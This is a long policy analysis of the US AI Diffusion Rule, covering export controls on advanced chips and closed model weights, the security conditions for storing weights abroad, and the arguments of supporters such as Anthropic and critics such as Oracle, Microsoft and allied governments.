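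Paragraph 14 covered the data centre, which had to meet FedRAMP High and nine further controls from the federal catalogue of security measures that FedRAMP uses. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The company had to give both the weights and its private training techniques the highest rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability. It also needed procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, and software and hardware mechanisms to detect tampering. The core server areas could have no windows, and parts of the building had to follow US Defense Department construction criteria.

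Under paragraph 15, which covered the weights and the connections to them, the company had to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems securely, keep logs of how people used its systems, and store covered weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used.

The most specific requirement limited how fast data could leave. For every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, the company had to work out what output rate the interface legitimately needed, monitor the output, and cap it at that rate. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, access had to go through a narrow, well-defined interface, secured against attempts to extract the model. For an 800-gigabyte model, that threshold is about 51 kilobytes, or around 8,500 words of plain text, per second. A popular chat service sends out far more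 than that across all its users, so it would have needed the narrow interface.

Paragraph 18 required the company to plan how it would vet everyone with access to the data centre or its systems. For unescorted access, it had to check people against US sanctions lists. It was also supposed to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a third-tier country, or for an organisation on the Entity List or a US sanctions list. People who had worked for other companies based in third-tier countries needed extra vetting, but the paragraph did not bar them. The company also had to run a programme against insider threats.

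### How the chip controls reached weights made abroad

A licence requirement on American weights alone would not have covered a model trained in, say, France. BIS reached such models through the chips, with a new foreign direct product rule in section 734.9(l). Suppose that a French company trained a closed model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations on H100s in Lyon, with no American staff, software or data:

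1. The H100s came from a factory in Taiwan but were subject to the EAR under the widened foreign direct product rule for chips.
2. Section 734.9(l) treated the data centre as a plant, the H100s as major components of the plant and the weights as its product. If the plant or a major component was a controlled chip or computer subject to the EAR, weights that met the definition in 4E091 were subject to the EAR too.
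3. The French company therefore had to comply with US law before it sent the weights to anyone else, including another company in France.
4. It could send them to a British company under AIA if the storage conditions were met. To send them to an Indian bank, it would have needed a licence from BIS, with a presumption of denial.

Fine-tuning the model later on other hardware would not have changed this. The rule did not cover models trained abroad entirely on chips outside the EAR. But BIS believed that nobody could train a model of this size without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology.

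The certificate that chip buyers signed under AIA also limited who could train a covered model. Without BIS's permission, buyers could not rent out the chips for such training to any company whose location, headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the first tier. An Indian company, for example, could not rent a cluster in Japan to train one without that permission.

Similarly, validated end users could not train covered models in second-tier countries, even for themselves. The American cloud company in the Malaysian example could have used its 60,000 H100s to run a covered model and to fine-tune it using up to 25% as many operations as the original training, but it would have needed BIS's permission to train the model in the first place. A Malaysian company with national status could not have stored the weights in its own data centre, because a facility outside the first tier qualified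 only if a first-tier company owned or operated it.

The regulation put no such training restriction on chips bought under the Low Processing Performance exception. This was a small omission, because the yearly allowance of 1,700 H100s, running at 40% of their rated speed, would have needed almost five years to reach 10^26 operations. Ordinary licences left a larger gap, since a single buyer that obtained a country's full allocation of 50,000 H100s could have reached the threshold in about two months. BIS could have attached conditions to the licence, and section 734.9(l) would have applied to the weights. But a company that trained a model in its own country and kept the only copy there would not have needed a licence for the weights, because it was not sending them anywhere.

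### Red flag 28

BIS publishes a list of red flags, or warning signs that a transaction may break the rules. An exporter that sees one is supposed to make enquiries before going ahead. The Diffusion Rule added red flag 28, which applies to companies that provide computing services to help train a covered model when the customer has its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the first tier.

BIS was mainly thinking of training inside the United States. If the American subsidiary of an Indian company had rented chips in Virginia, trained a covered model and received the weights there, nothing would have left the country. WilmerHale notes that BIS considered providing computing capacity to be outside the EAR. But the subsidiary could then have sent the weights to its parent in minutes. If it had done so without a licence, the cloud company might have been guilty of aiding and abetting the violation.

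Under red flag 28, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If the customer did, the company had to apply for any required licence or tell the customer to do so. The rule did not forbid the training, and the red flag depended heavily on the customer answering honestly.

### Access over the internet

The control on weights did not cover serving a model online. BIS stated in its introduction that the rule placed no new restrictions on access through applications or application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. A company in Vietnam could have kept using a covered model as long as the weights stayed with the developer. The EAR's older restrictions on particular users and uses remained in force. (BIS took up access to models separately, in letters to companies in June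 2026.)

The location of the servers still mattered. An American developer could have served Vietnamese customers from Virginia without a licence, but it would have had to put a copy of the weights in Hanoi and meet the storage conditions to serve them from a data centre there.

Validated end users could also offer API access and rent out chips for inference. BIS committed not to prohibit this unless it put equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API but keep the resulting weights themselves. The Vietnamese company could therefore have had its own customised version of a covered model, but it could not have received the weights.

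## The case for controlling chips and weights together

The Diffusion Rule let people abroad use a covered model over the internet but restricted who could hold a copy of its weights. BIS explained the difference in the rule's preamble, available from FR Tracker. Developers usually build safeguards into advanced models so that a chatbot will refuse, for example, to help with a chemical weapon. Someone who has the weights can remove these safeguards more easily than someone who only uses the model online. The developer also cannot take back a copy of the weights, though it can close a customer's account. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtains a model's weights and might then have all of the model's capabilities permanently.

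BIS took its list of dangers largely from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which had assessed in February 2024 that AI models could support military applications, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. But BIS also gave reasons in the preamble not to ban exports. It thought the world would miss much of the benefit of advanced AI unless trustworthy organisations abroad could get large numbers of chips, or the models themselves. It also thought American developers might need to build clusters and store models abroad to keep their lead.

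BIS believed export law could manage these competing aims because nobody can use a model without its weights, and producing those takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. A model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse engineer, so a rival needs either the finished weights or the chips to make its own. The government can require a licence for both. Four arguments connect the two controls. BIS made some of them itself, and others need a step that BIS left out or that outside analysts supplied.

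### Copying weights instead of training

A country that cannot get enough chips to train an advanced model can get the same result by copying the weights of an existing one. Weight controls also depend on chip controls. In the rule's preamble, BIS argues that controlling weights would work because hostile actors who lack them "will not be able to train their own" without thousands of advanced chips, which assumes that the chip controls work too.

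A 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, supports the premise about copying. It says that weights are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and that a thief could abuse them almost without restraint. The report is about theft, which export licensing does not directly prevent, but BIS treated theft and unauthorised resale as one problem, diversion, which becomes more likely as more copies go abroad.

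Under chip controls alone, American companies had generally been free to send their best models to Chinese buyers. If the US had controlled only weights, those buyers could have bought chips and trained comparable models themselves. Adding the weight control to the 2023 chip rules would have prevented direct sales of models, but Chinese companies could still have bought chips through third countries. BIS cited press reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was required.

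The ease of copying weights also explains why BIS set a presumption of denial for them but was willing to approve chip exports up to a quota. It thought that once anyone had diverted a set of weights, it would be hard to stop further copies from spreading.

This reasoning applies only to models that a rival can't easily get elsewhere. Models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were already on servers around the world, and foreign developers had comparable ones, so BIS considered a control on them pointless. BIS said, without giving test results, that government experts expected the next generation, trained above that threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

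A week after BIS announced the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes it as an engineering feat that "dramatically lowered the barrier to AI diffusion globally", and says that American policy went from extreme confidence to self-doubt within days. According to Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), DeepSeek had bought 10,000 Nvidia A100s, the predecessor of the H100, before export controls covered them. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips would need about two and a half years to reach the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. BIS may therefore have been right that nobody could reach the threshold without a large cluster. R1 is better evidence against the assumption that a developer had to get near the threshold to compete.

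### Large clusters and the risk of theft

Another argument is that the location of large clusters determines where developers keep weights, and therefore who might be able to steal them. BIS came close to making this argument in the rule's preamble. It wanted American developers to store their most advanced weights abroad only under strict security, and companies to build the clusters that train such models in places with a low risk of diversion. It described its strategy as focused on the physical locations of weights and large clusters, but did not say that the location of the clusters determines the location of the weights.

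A chip can only work with weights that are in its memory, so a cluster that trains or runs a model must have a full copy of the model's weights. Developers also save intermediate versions during training in case something fails. If an American company trains its best model in a Gulf state, copies of the model will be there, within reach of local staff and of a government that can send police into the building.

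The connection is weaker in the other direction, because keeping large clusters out of a country does not keep weights out. A few servers are enough to run a model, and most second-tier companies could have bought far more than that without a licence. A backup copy needs no AI chips. Chip limits alone would therefore have prevented a few very large targets from appearing abroad, but many small ones could still have appeared, which is a good reason to have storage conditions as well.

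If the rule had only set conditions for storing weights, a developer could have put its largest cluster in any second-tier country, as long as the building passed the audit. Guards and audits help against burglars and dishonest employees, but much less against a host government that decides to take control of the site.

This argument assumes that the risk of theft depends heavily on location. Some of the risk surely does, because insiders and host governments are tied to particular places. But hackers can attack from anywhere. An intruder abroad could copy weights from a server in California without involving an exporter, and neither the chip controls nor the weight controls would have prevented it. RAND warned that if AI improved quickly, developers would need to invest far more in security than they were on course to do. BIS accepted that some risk remained even with an approved company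 in an allied country.

### American chips and foreign weights

In its legal argument for joining the controls, BIS said that weights made abroad with American technology were just as dangerous as weights made in the United States. It brought the foreign-made weights under US law by treating advanced chips as a major component of the "plant" that produced the weights.

The weight control in section 734.9(l) applied only if the chips used to train the model were subject to the EAR, so it depended on a change to the chip rules. Until January 2025, the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips applied to certain groups of countries, so an H100 shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in France could remain outside US jurisdiction. BIS replaced the list of country groups with the word "worldwide". Without that change, US law would often not have covered weights that a French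 company trained on such chips.

Controlling weights didn't require caps on chips, however. BIS could have extended its jurisdiction to chips everywhere, let friendly countries buy as many as they wanted, and still controlled the weights they produced. This argument supports regulating both chips and weights, but it doesn't justify limiting how many chips India or Poland could have.

The chip controls left a gap that only a control on foreign weights could close. Companies in first-tier countries could buy chips without limit. Without a control on foreign weights, a French or Japanese developer could have trained an advanced closed model on American-designed chips and sold the weights to a Chinese company, and BIS would have needed another legal basis to object.

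The legal argument also depends on foreign developers' need for chips made with US technology. If Chinese chips became good and plentiful enough to train covered models, a foreign developer could use them and avoid American jurisdiction.

Publishing the weights was an easier way to avoid the controls. Harithas argues that the exemption for published weights gave second-tier countries a reason to favour open models, and that China could present itself as the patron of open development while the United States built a "walled garden". The incentive was real but probably narrower than he suggests. A foreign developer could keep its weights at home and sell access over the internet without a licence. It had a reason to publish mainly if it wanted customers abroad to hold copies, and it could not then have charged for them.

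### Running a leaked model

The remaining argument is that chip controls serve as a fallback. If a rival gets the weights anyway, a shortage of chips still limits how many people can use the model and how much work it can do.

Among the rule's supporters, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, comes closest to making this argument. Its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* predicts that countries with the most advanced models "and the capacity to deploy them broadly" will have a strategic advantage. The institute considers computing power the most promising means of steering AI towards the United States and its partners, because training and deployment both need a lot of it. Its point is about national power in general, but it also applies to stolen weights, because a thief gets the model but not the capacity to deploy it.

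The preamble partly makes the same argument. It notes that in December 2024 BIS put controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to AI chips, and describes this memory as critical to "AI training and inference at scale". Chip controls would therefore have kept some value after model weights leaked, while weight controls would have had almost none, since anyone with a copy could run it on any suitable hardware.

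But BIS also gave reasons to doubt how much this would help. It had based its earlier controls on the judgment that foreign militaries and intelligence services could benefit from even small quantities of advanced chips. The terrorist organisation in its example would not need a service for millions of users either. It would need a few servers and some time. A chip shortage could make a large difference if a rival wanted to use a model throughout its economy or armed forces, and very little if it wanted help with one weapon. (A later section works through the numbers.)

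This creates some tension with the argument about copying. If a copy without many chips is worth much less than the original, BIS had less reason to guard the weights so closely, but if it is nearly as valuable, limiting chips offers little protection after a leak. Supporters can hold both views only by separating the harms, so that the weight control is mainly for misuse that takes little computing and the chip limits are for large-scale military and economic competition. Each control then covers a danger that the other handles badly, but if the weights leak, chip limits offer little protection against the worst case that BIS described.

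The argument about where clusters are located also depends on the argument about copying, because the location of the weights matters only if a stolen copy is valuable. The legal argument depends less on the others. It follows from the text of the regulation even if no one steals a model, as long as developers abroad keep using chips subject to US law.

### Keeping the most advanced training at home

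The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to do more than prevent diversion. It said that foreign companies and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures would receive access to advanced models and to the large clusters needed to train them. Access to models was more limited than this suggests, because a company based in a second-tier country would normally have had to use a covered model online, however good its security was.

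For chips, the preamble describes a staged release. BIS expected a delay to give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop protections before the most advanced weights and largest clusters spread around the world. BIS said ordinary licences would allow second-tier countries to develop "any AI models short of the frontier". Since a full country allocation was enough to train a model above 10^26 operations, this claim makes sense only if BIS expected leading developers to move well beyond that figure by 2027.

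The other purpose was to keep the United States and its allies dominant in AI infrastructure. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* connects this to the requirement that companies with universal approval keep 75% of their computing power in first-tier countries. The law firm also sees the rule as a response to demand from Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others with their own foreign policy ambitions.

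Anthropic, the American developer of the closed-weight Claude models, made the economic case more forcefully than BIS. It argued that there would not be enough chips or electrical equipment in the near term to build large data centres both in the United States and overseas. Some governments were offering very large subsidies and plentiful energy. Without controls, it warned, the United States could become a net consumer of other countries' computing power within three to five years. It compared this to the decline in the American share of semiconductor production, which it said had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%, and to China's control of more than 90% of the solar panel industry.

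The comparison is imperfect. The United States lost chip and solar manufacturing over decades to cheaper or heavily subsidised producers, but SemiAnalysis data suggested that it still had more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity when BIS issued the rule. Anthropic could reply that the time to act was before the capacity moved. Anthropic also saw building abroad mainly as a danger, whereas BIS thought, as the preamble explains, that American developers might have to build large clusters abroad to stay ahead. The rule's percentage limits were a compromise between these views, which let a large American company put up to a quarter of its computing power in second-tier countries.

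RAND researcher Lennart Heim opens *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (January 2025) by asking how the United States and its main partners can lead in AI, manage the security risks and spread the benefits, all at the same time (opening reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*). He describes the rule as an attempt to do this by using computing power as a "strategic leverage point". That leverage lasts only as long as other governments can't get similar chips without accepting American security conditions.

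### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic filed its comment on 29 April 2025, two weeks before Commerce announced it was withdrawing the rule. The company said it strongly supported the rule and wanted the government to strengthen it. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the rule, which would have limited the computing power available to many foreign competitors but put no new restriction on selling access to models online.

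The comment is almost entirely about chips. One sentence asks for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights", without defending the 10^26 threshold or explaining how the two controls fit together. Its main claim is that China was short of computing power and that the shortage was holding it back. Anthropic offered several pieces of evidence:

- DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named the embargo on advanced chips as the company's main constraint. He also said that Chinese developers might need up to four times as much computing power as American ones to get the same results.
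- Epoch AI had found that since late 2021, American developers had increased their training compute about fivefold each year, and Chinese developers only about threefold.
- Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 910C, did half as many operations per watt as Nvidia's GB200.
- By 2027, countries restricted to older chips could face training costs ten times as high as those of countries with current ones.

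Liang's first statement is good evidence that the controls hurt DeepSeek. His fourfold figure is less relevant, because it seems to describe how efficiently Chinese developers used computing power and data, not how many chips the embargo kept from them. The controls could not have started the slowdown in the Epoch trend, though they may have prolonged it, because Chinese growth slowed in late 2021 and BIS did not release its first broad chip controls until October 2022. The tenfold estimate is plausible as arithmetic. If chip performance doubles every two years, it rises about elevenfold between 2020, when the A100 came out, and 2027. But the estimate holds only if the restricted countries remain at the older level, without better chips of their own or a steady supply of smuggled ones.

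Anthropic argued that a worldwide licence requirement was needed because Chinese buyers kept setting up shell companies in third countries. Some of the smuggling cases it cited have little to do with that argument. In one, a South Korean company sent China 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $230 each. Anthropic put the price of an H100 at around $23,500, so these were clearly not advanced AI chips. In another, a smuggler hid Intel processors for ordinary PCs in a false pregnancy bump. A Singapore prosecution over $390 million worth of servers is much stronger evidence. If the whole sum had been spent on H100s at $23,500 each, it would have bought more than 16,000.

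### Changes that supporters wanted

Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary the company published the next day, makes three proposals. One is to let second-tier countries with good data-centre security get more chips, or move up a tier, through agreements with the United States. The rule already allowed such agreements to double a country's allocation. In the full comment, Anthropic wanted to require countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign one before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The host government would have to align its export controls with US controls, act against smuggling and remote use by China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. These conditions would have gone further than the rule did on remote access.

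Anthropic also wanted BIS to lower the limit of 1,700 H100s a year that second-tier companies could buy without a licence. It warned that smugglers could make several purchases just below the limit. Because the limit applied to a whole corporate group, a smuggler would have needed several companies with no common parent. Smugglers who routinely set up shell companies could have arranged this, so the concern was reasonable. Ten such companies could have imported 17,000 H100s a year. But a lower limit would also have required more universities and hospitals to apply for licences. Anthropic proposed no figure and left the choice to the End-User Review Committee, the interagency body that decides on validated end users.

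The third proposal was more money for enforcement at BIS. Anthropic also asked the government to keep the rule and its deadlines in place while making any changes, because a pause would give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips. It pointed out that they had ordered $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market, before the United States restricted it in April 2025. Those orders were legal, but they show how quickly buyers respond when they expect a restriction.

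In *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, addresses export controls in general and discusses how they might support a coordinated pause in dangerous AI development. It also asks regulators to account for algorithmic progress and for the difference between a model's main training run and other uses of chips. Both affect the design of joint controls. As training methods improve, developers can make equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations misses more of them. And if developers get more of a model's ability from computing done after the main training run, including while it answers questions, limits based on the size of training clusters may target the wrong quantity.

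## The case against the rule: lost markets, offended partners and heavy procedure

Nvidia and its largest customers thought the chip limits were far too tight, though Anthropic thought they were too loose. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and the cloud company Oracle had lobbied against the rule, and that Nvidia earned more from chip sales abroad than in the United States.

None of these companies argued for selling advanced chips freely to China. Oracle's executive vice president, Ken Glueck (2025), in *America Last?*, accepted that export controls had a role in keeping the newest chips from Chinese buyers, but he wanted BIS to withdraw the Diffusion Rule and start again with a proposal that industry could discuss. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the trade group of American chip companies, asked for "a significant rethink". Microsoft, in *The Trump administration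 can avoid a strategic misstep* (February 2025), proposed amending the rule by removing the caps and the second tier but keeping the security standards for data centres and the restrictions on how customers could use AI.

### Five days before a change of president

The Biden administration announced the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, and published it two days later. John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, complained in the *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) that officials were rushing out a major change of policy "without any meaningful input from industry". Nvidia called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review".

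Nvidia said the rule was over 200 pages long, Oracle said 168 and Microsoft said 41. Glueck explains part of the difference by noting that an earlier draft was longer than 200 pages. Microsoft's figure counts pages in the Federal Register, which prints in three narrow columns of small type.

"Drafted in secret" is an exaggeration, because large companies had some warning. CCIA (2025), another technology trade group, had joined four other associations in December 2024 in a letter to the administration about the rule's reported contents. On 19 December, Glueck (2024), in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, compared the proposal to the Clipper Chip, a failed government encryption scheme of the 1990s. His next attack, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), discussed a draft in some detail ten days before the rule was published. That draft gave companies 60 days to comply, and the published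 rule gave them 120. But reading leaked drafts is not the same as being consulted, and smaller companies and foreign governments had less chance to read them.

BIS invited comments after publication, but the deadline was 15 May, the day companies had to start complying. Nobody could expect a comment to change the rule before it applied, which is why the Semiconductor Industry Association filed a month early.

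BIS usually defends interim final rules by arguing that advance notice lets buyers stockpile, and there is some evidence for that here. Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* reports that Colonel Elad Dvir, who headed the Israeli defence ministry's AI branch, told members of parliament that the ministry was speeding up its purchases before the rule took effect. Israel was a friendly buyer acting legally, and a Chinese buyer with a shell company would have had at least as much reason to hurry. That argument defends the lack of notice better than the timing, since the administration had been working on chip controls for more than two years. The timing also left a contentious system to successors who had not designed it and might not keep it.

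### The burden on companies

Nvidia said the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs", and the Semiconductor Industry Association made a similar complaint about consumer products. These complaints were mostly wrong in practice because, although the licence requirement was very broad, an older exception let companies ship most gaming chips to any country outside the third tier. The association was more accurate when it said the rule treated data-centre chips the same way whatever their purpose. A hospital group that bought 3,000 H100s would have needed a licence or an approved supplier even if it never trained a large model.

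The association's detailed objections are more persuasive than its general ones:

- **Repairs.** The manufacturing exception covered development, production and storage. The EAR classify maintenance, repair and refurbishment as "use", so a company might have needed a licence to send chips to a repair shop.
- **Replacements.** If a chip failed and no other exception applied, its replacement would have counted against the country's cap as though it were an additional chip.
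- **Unfinished chips.** A separate BIS rule, published a day later, presumed that many silicon wafers were destined for advanced data-centre chips. The association warned that the same wafer could count against several caps as it moved between factories. The manufacturing exception should have prevented much of this, because shipments under it did not count, but not when a shipment fell outside the exception.
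- **Missing figures.** If BIS had not approved a chip's designer, the factory could not rely on the designer's specifications. It then had no way to calculate the chip's TPP, which it needed for the licence application.

BIS could have fixed all of these problems with amendments. They suggest the drafters would have benefited from talking to manufacturers, but they are not arguments against limiting chip exports.

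Oracle found what looks like a more serious mistake. Validated end users had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's cloud security standard. Glueck points out that one of its controls requires data centres to be in the United States or somewhere under US jurisdiction, and he concludes that no data centre abroad complied. Taken literally, the requirement would have made it impossible to qualify for a programme meant to approve data centres abroad. BIS surely did not intend this, but a company would have wanted written confirmation before spending money on an application.

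Glueck's arithmetic is less reliable. He divides the 25% share that universal status allowed for the second tier by the 7% limit for one country, and says the limit "effectively shrinks 143 countries down to three and a half". That would be true only if a company used the full 7% wherever it built, but it could have put 1% in each of 25 countries.

Glueck has a better argument about the percentages. If a company installed more chips for video games in the United States, it could install more chips of any kind in India. But the risk of diversion in India depends on what is there, not on how many chips the company has in the United States. BIS could answer that the percentages were also meant to keep most of the industry's computing power in the United States, but it would then be conceding that they were partly industrial policy, as Glueck charged.

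The Semiconductor Industry Association also worried about competition. It predicted that companies would apply early and ask for more than they needed, to secure a share of a country's allocation and to keep rivals out. The purchase order requirement would have made this harder, but a large cloud company could have placed a real order big enough to fill a small country's cap. The association thought universal status would create a "global oligopoly" of a few cloud companies. The Malaysian example supports this concern, since only the largest cloud companies could have used that status for the project.

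Microsoft opposed the caps even though it was one of the few companies the rule would have favoured. It said that customers in second-tier countries had begun to doubt whether they could buy enough computing power from it in future. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, and argued that it could keep investing at that level only if it could also sell abroad.

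Microsoft's support for the security standards is significant because it would have had to pay to meet them, though it could afford them more easily than a smaller competitor could. Like Anthropic, Microsoft wanted BIS to have the money to process applications quickly and catch smugglers. The Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that BIS had the staff to run the system at all, at a time when the new administration was cutting the federal workforce.

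Oracle proposed a narrower rule, under which BIS would regulate very large data centres and leave ordinary cloud services alone. Glueck argued that only these centres could train the most advanced models and that they use too much electricity to hide. He said nobody could secretly divert large numbers of chips from American cloud companies, because they closely monitor the chips that generate their revenue. That is plausible for those companies, but it doesn't address distributors that sell servers to strangers, as in the Singapore prosecution that Anthropic cited, or Chinese customers who rent the chips.

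### Allies in the second tier

The ranking of countries caused trouble immediately. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists 17 EU members in the second tier, including Austria, Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg and Poland. The other ten were in the first. Nineteen NATO allies were in the second tier, not the "more than twenty" that the Semiconductor Industry Association counted.

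Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the European commissioners responsible for technology and trade, said in a joint statement on 13 January that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Members of the European Parliament objected that the rule divided the single market, where companies are supposed to operate on equal terms. A German company could have bought unlimited chips for a data centre in Berlin but not for one in Warsaw. A Polish company would have faced limits in both cities because it was headquartered in Poland.

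Poland objected most strongly. Its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called the decision "incomprehensible", and his ministry said nobody had consulted it, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). President Andrzej Duda took the decision to mean that Washington did not count Poland among its most trusted allies, according to remarks translated in Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025).

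The immediate effect on Polish buyers would have been small. Gawkowski's deputy, Dariusz Standerski, told Polish radio that Poland was using less than 10% of its limit (Notes from Poland, 2025). Under the rule, the share would have been even lower, because BIS would have counted only chips licensed from 2025 onwards. Standerski was more concerned about planning. A ministry buying computers over several years could not know what the limits would be after 2027, or whether a new administration would change which countries faced them.

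Other Polish critics focused on training rather than everyday use. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, predicts that 50,000 advanced chips would not be enough in the long term for private companies in second-tier countries to create leading models. BIS intended something close to this for countries relying on ordinary licences.

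The Swiss government did not know why Switzerland was in the second tier. Glueck says that the leaked draft had placed both Switzerland and Poland in the first tier, but that they were dropped from that tier within about two weeks. Digitec, a Swiss retailer's magazine, quotes the economics minister, Guy Parmelin, asking whether the Americans had security concerns or wanted to slow development in Switzerland. In April the government confirmed that it had hired the American law firm Akin Gump to help it regain full access to AI chips, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*.

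In February, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Howard Lutnick, then Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, for an exemption. Netanyahu later said the Americans planned to remove the restrictions, but a senior US official told Axios, "We can't start making exceptions right now" (*Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver*, 2025). Globes expected most Israeli companies and institutions to stay under the threshold of 1,700 H100s a year. It thought the greater danger was that American cloud companies would build elsewhere and Israeli founders would follow them.

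**India** had a stronger practical complaint. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) summarises an April meeting between officials from both countries, companies and outside experts. An executive of an American chip company said that India would soon exceed its cap, which would cover only about 17,000 next-generation chips. The executive also expected the 7% limit to affect American cloud companies that already had large operations in India. Every second-tier country had the same allocation, so India would have had one H100 for roughly every 29,000 people, compared with one for every 14 in Luxembourg.

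The participants did not reject the rule's purpose. Chaudhuri and Mohanty write that its aims of stopping chip trafficking and keeping training centres from moving to hostile countries are still sound. They recommend caps that account for a country's population, AI use and friendliness to the United States.

Supporters of the rule could reply that second-tier status was much less restrictive than an embargo. Small buyers needed no licence, approved companies could build much larger data centres than the country cap alone would have allowed, and a government could double its allocation by signing an agreement. The ranking also gave governments a reason to improve their controls. Globes attributes Israel's second-tier status to its failure to pass rules against technology leaking to China, and to successive governments' failure to finish a technology agreement with the United States.

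This reply was weak in early 2025 because no country had signed an agreement when BIS published the rule, and the officials who had designed the agreements were about to leave. Washington promised Poland consultations, but that would not have helped a company that had to order chips that spring. Larger quotas also would not have addressed the Europeans' complaint, because an agreement would have doubled Poland's allocation but left the country in the second tier, with Germany still in the first.

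BIS also made the ranking harder to defend by creating its own list when the EAR already had a group of trusted countries, A:5, which included Poland, Switzerland and India. The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted BIS to use the existing groups. BIS may have had good reasons not to, such as poor enforcement in some of those countries, but it gave only general criteria and did not explain individual decisions. Globes' *US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon* explains the ranking by saying that second-tier countries "do not regulate exports to China". That is wrong for the EU members in that tier, which apply the same EU regulation on sensitive exports as Germany and France, though each country enforces it separately.

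### The claim that buyers would turn to China

The opponents' most important argument was that the caps would help China, the country they were aimed at. If customers in second-tier countries could not get enough American chips, they would buy Chinese ones, and the United States would lose both the sales and its influence over how those countries used AI.

The claim varied a good deal between companies. Nvidia warned in its statement that the rule would weaken American competitiveness, but did not predict there that anyone would buy Chinese chips. Microsoft called the rule a "gift" to China's AI sector and compared it to the rise of Chinese companies in 5G mobile networks. Breaking Defense (2025) also mentions a comparison with Chinese drones, which arguably took over the world market after the United States restricted its own exports.

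Oracle made the most extreme claim, with Glueck writing in his January post that the rule would take 80% of the world chip market from American companies and "hand it to the Chinese". His footnote links to a news article, with no calculation. The figure cannot be a share of sales at the time, because Harithas put more than three quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity in first-tier countries, where the rule set no general quantity limit. Glueck may have been thinking of the share of countries that faced caps.

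The Semiconductor Industry Association sensibly wanted the government to check whether foreign products "comparable in quality and in sufficient quantities" were available before it restricted American ones. But the evidence in its own comments on the caps would not meet that test. The association cites news reports about Alibaba's cloud business abroad and a Huawei data centre in Egypt. These reports show that Chinese companies were competing for cloud customers, which matters, but not that they had many AI chips to export.

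The caps would have moved most second-tier demand to China only if they had blocked purchases that buyers wanted to make and China had chips left over after supplying its own companies. Buyers would also have had to prefer those chips to waiting for American ones or using an American cloud service from another country.

Poland was far below its limit, and most Israeli buyers would not have needed a licence. The argument is stronger for India and the Gulf states, which wanted to build more than the country caps would have allowed. It therefore depends mainly on a few large buyers, whose orders would have been the hardest for China to fill.

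### How many chips Huawei could supply

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them to customers in China. Kessler was defending export controls and had a reason to prefer a low estimate. In September Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. That was roughly double its output for 2025, which implies about 300,000 for 2025.

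A 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is around 12,500, or about four fifths of an H100's. On Kessler's estimate, the whole of Huawei's output for 2025 came to:

200,000 × 12,500 = 2.5 billion TPP

That is slightly more than the Diffusion Rule would have let three countries import over three years on ordinary licences. Huawei's plan for 2026 comes to about 7.5 billion TPP, which would have filled the same three-year allowance for nine or ten countries if the company had sold nothing at home.

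It could hardly have done that. Chinese developers were so short of chips that they had ordered $16 billion worth of Nvidia's weaker H20. Huawei also could not increase production at will, because its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, could not buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the controls of December 2024 restricted supplies of the fast memory that AI chips need. Glueck argued that buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. They can, but this takes more electricity and more complicated networks, and it makes a shortage of chips worse.

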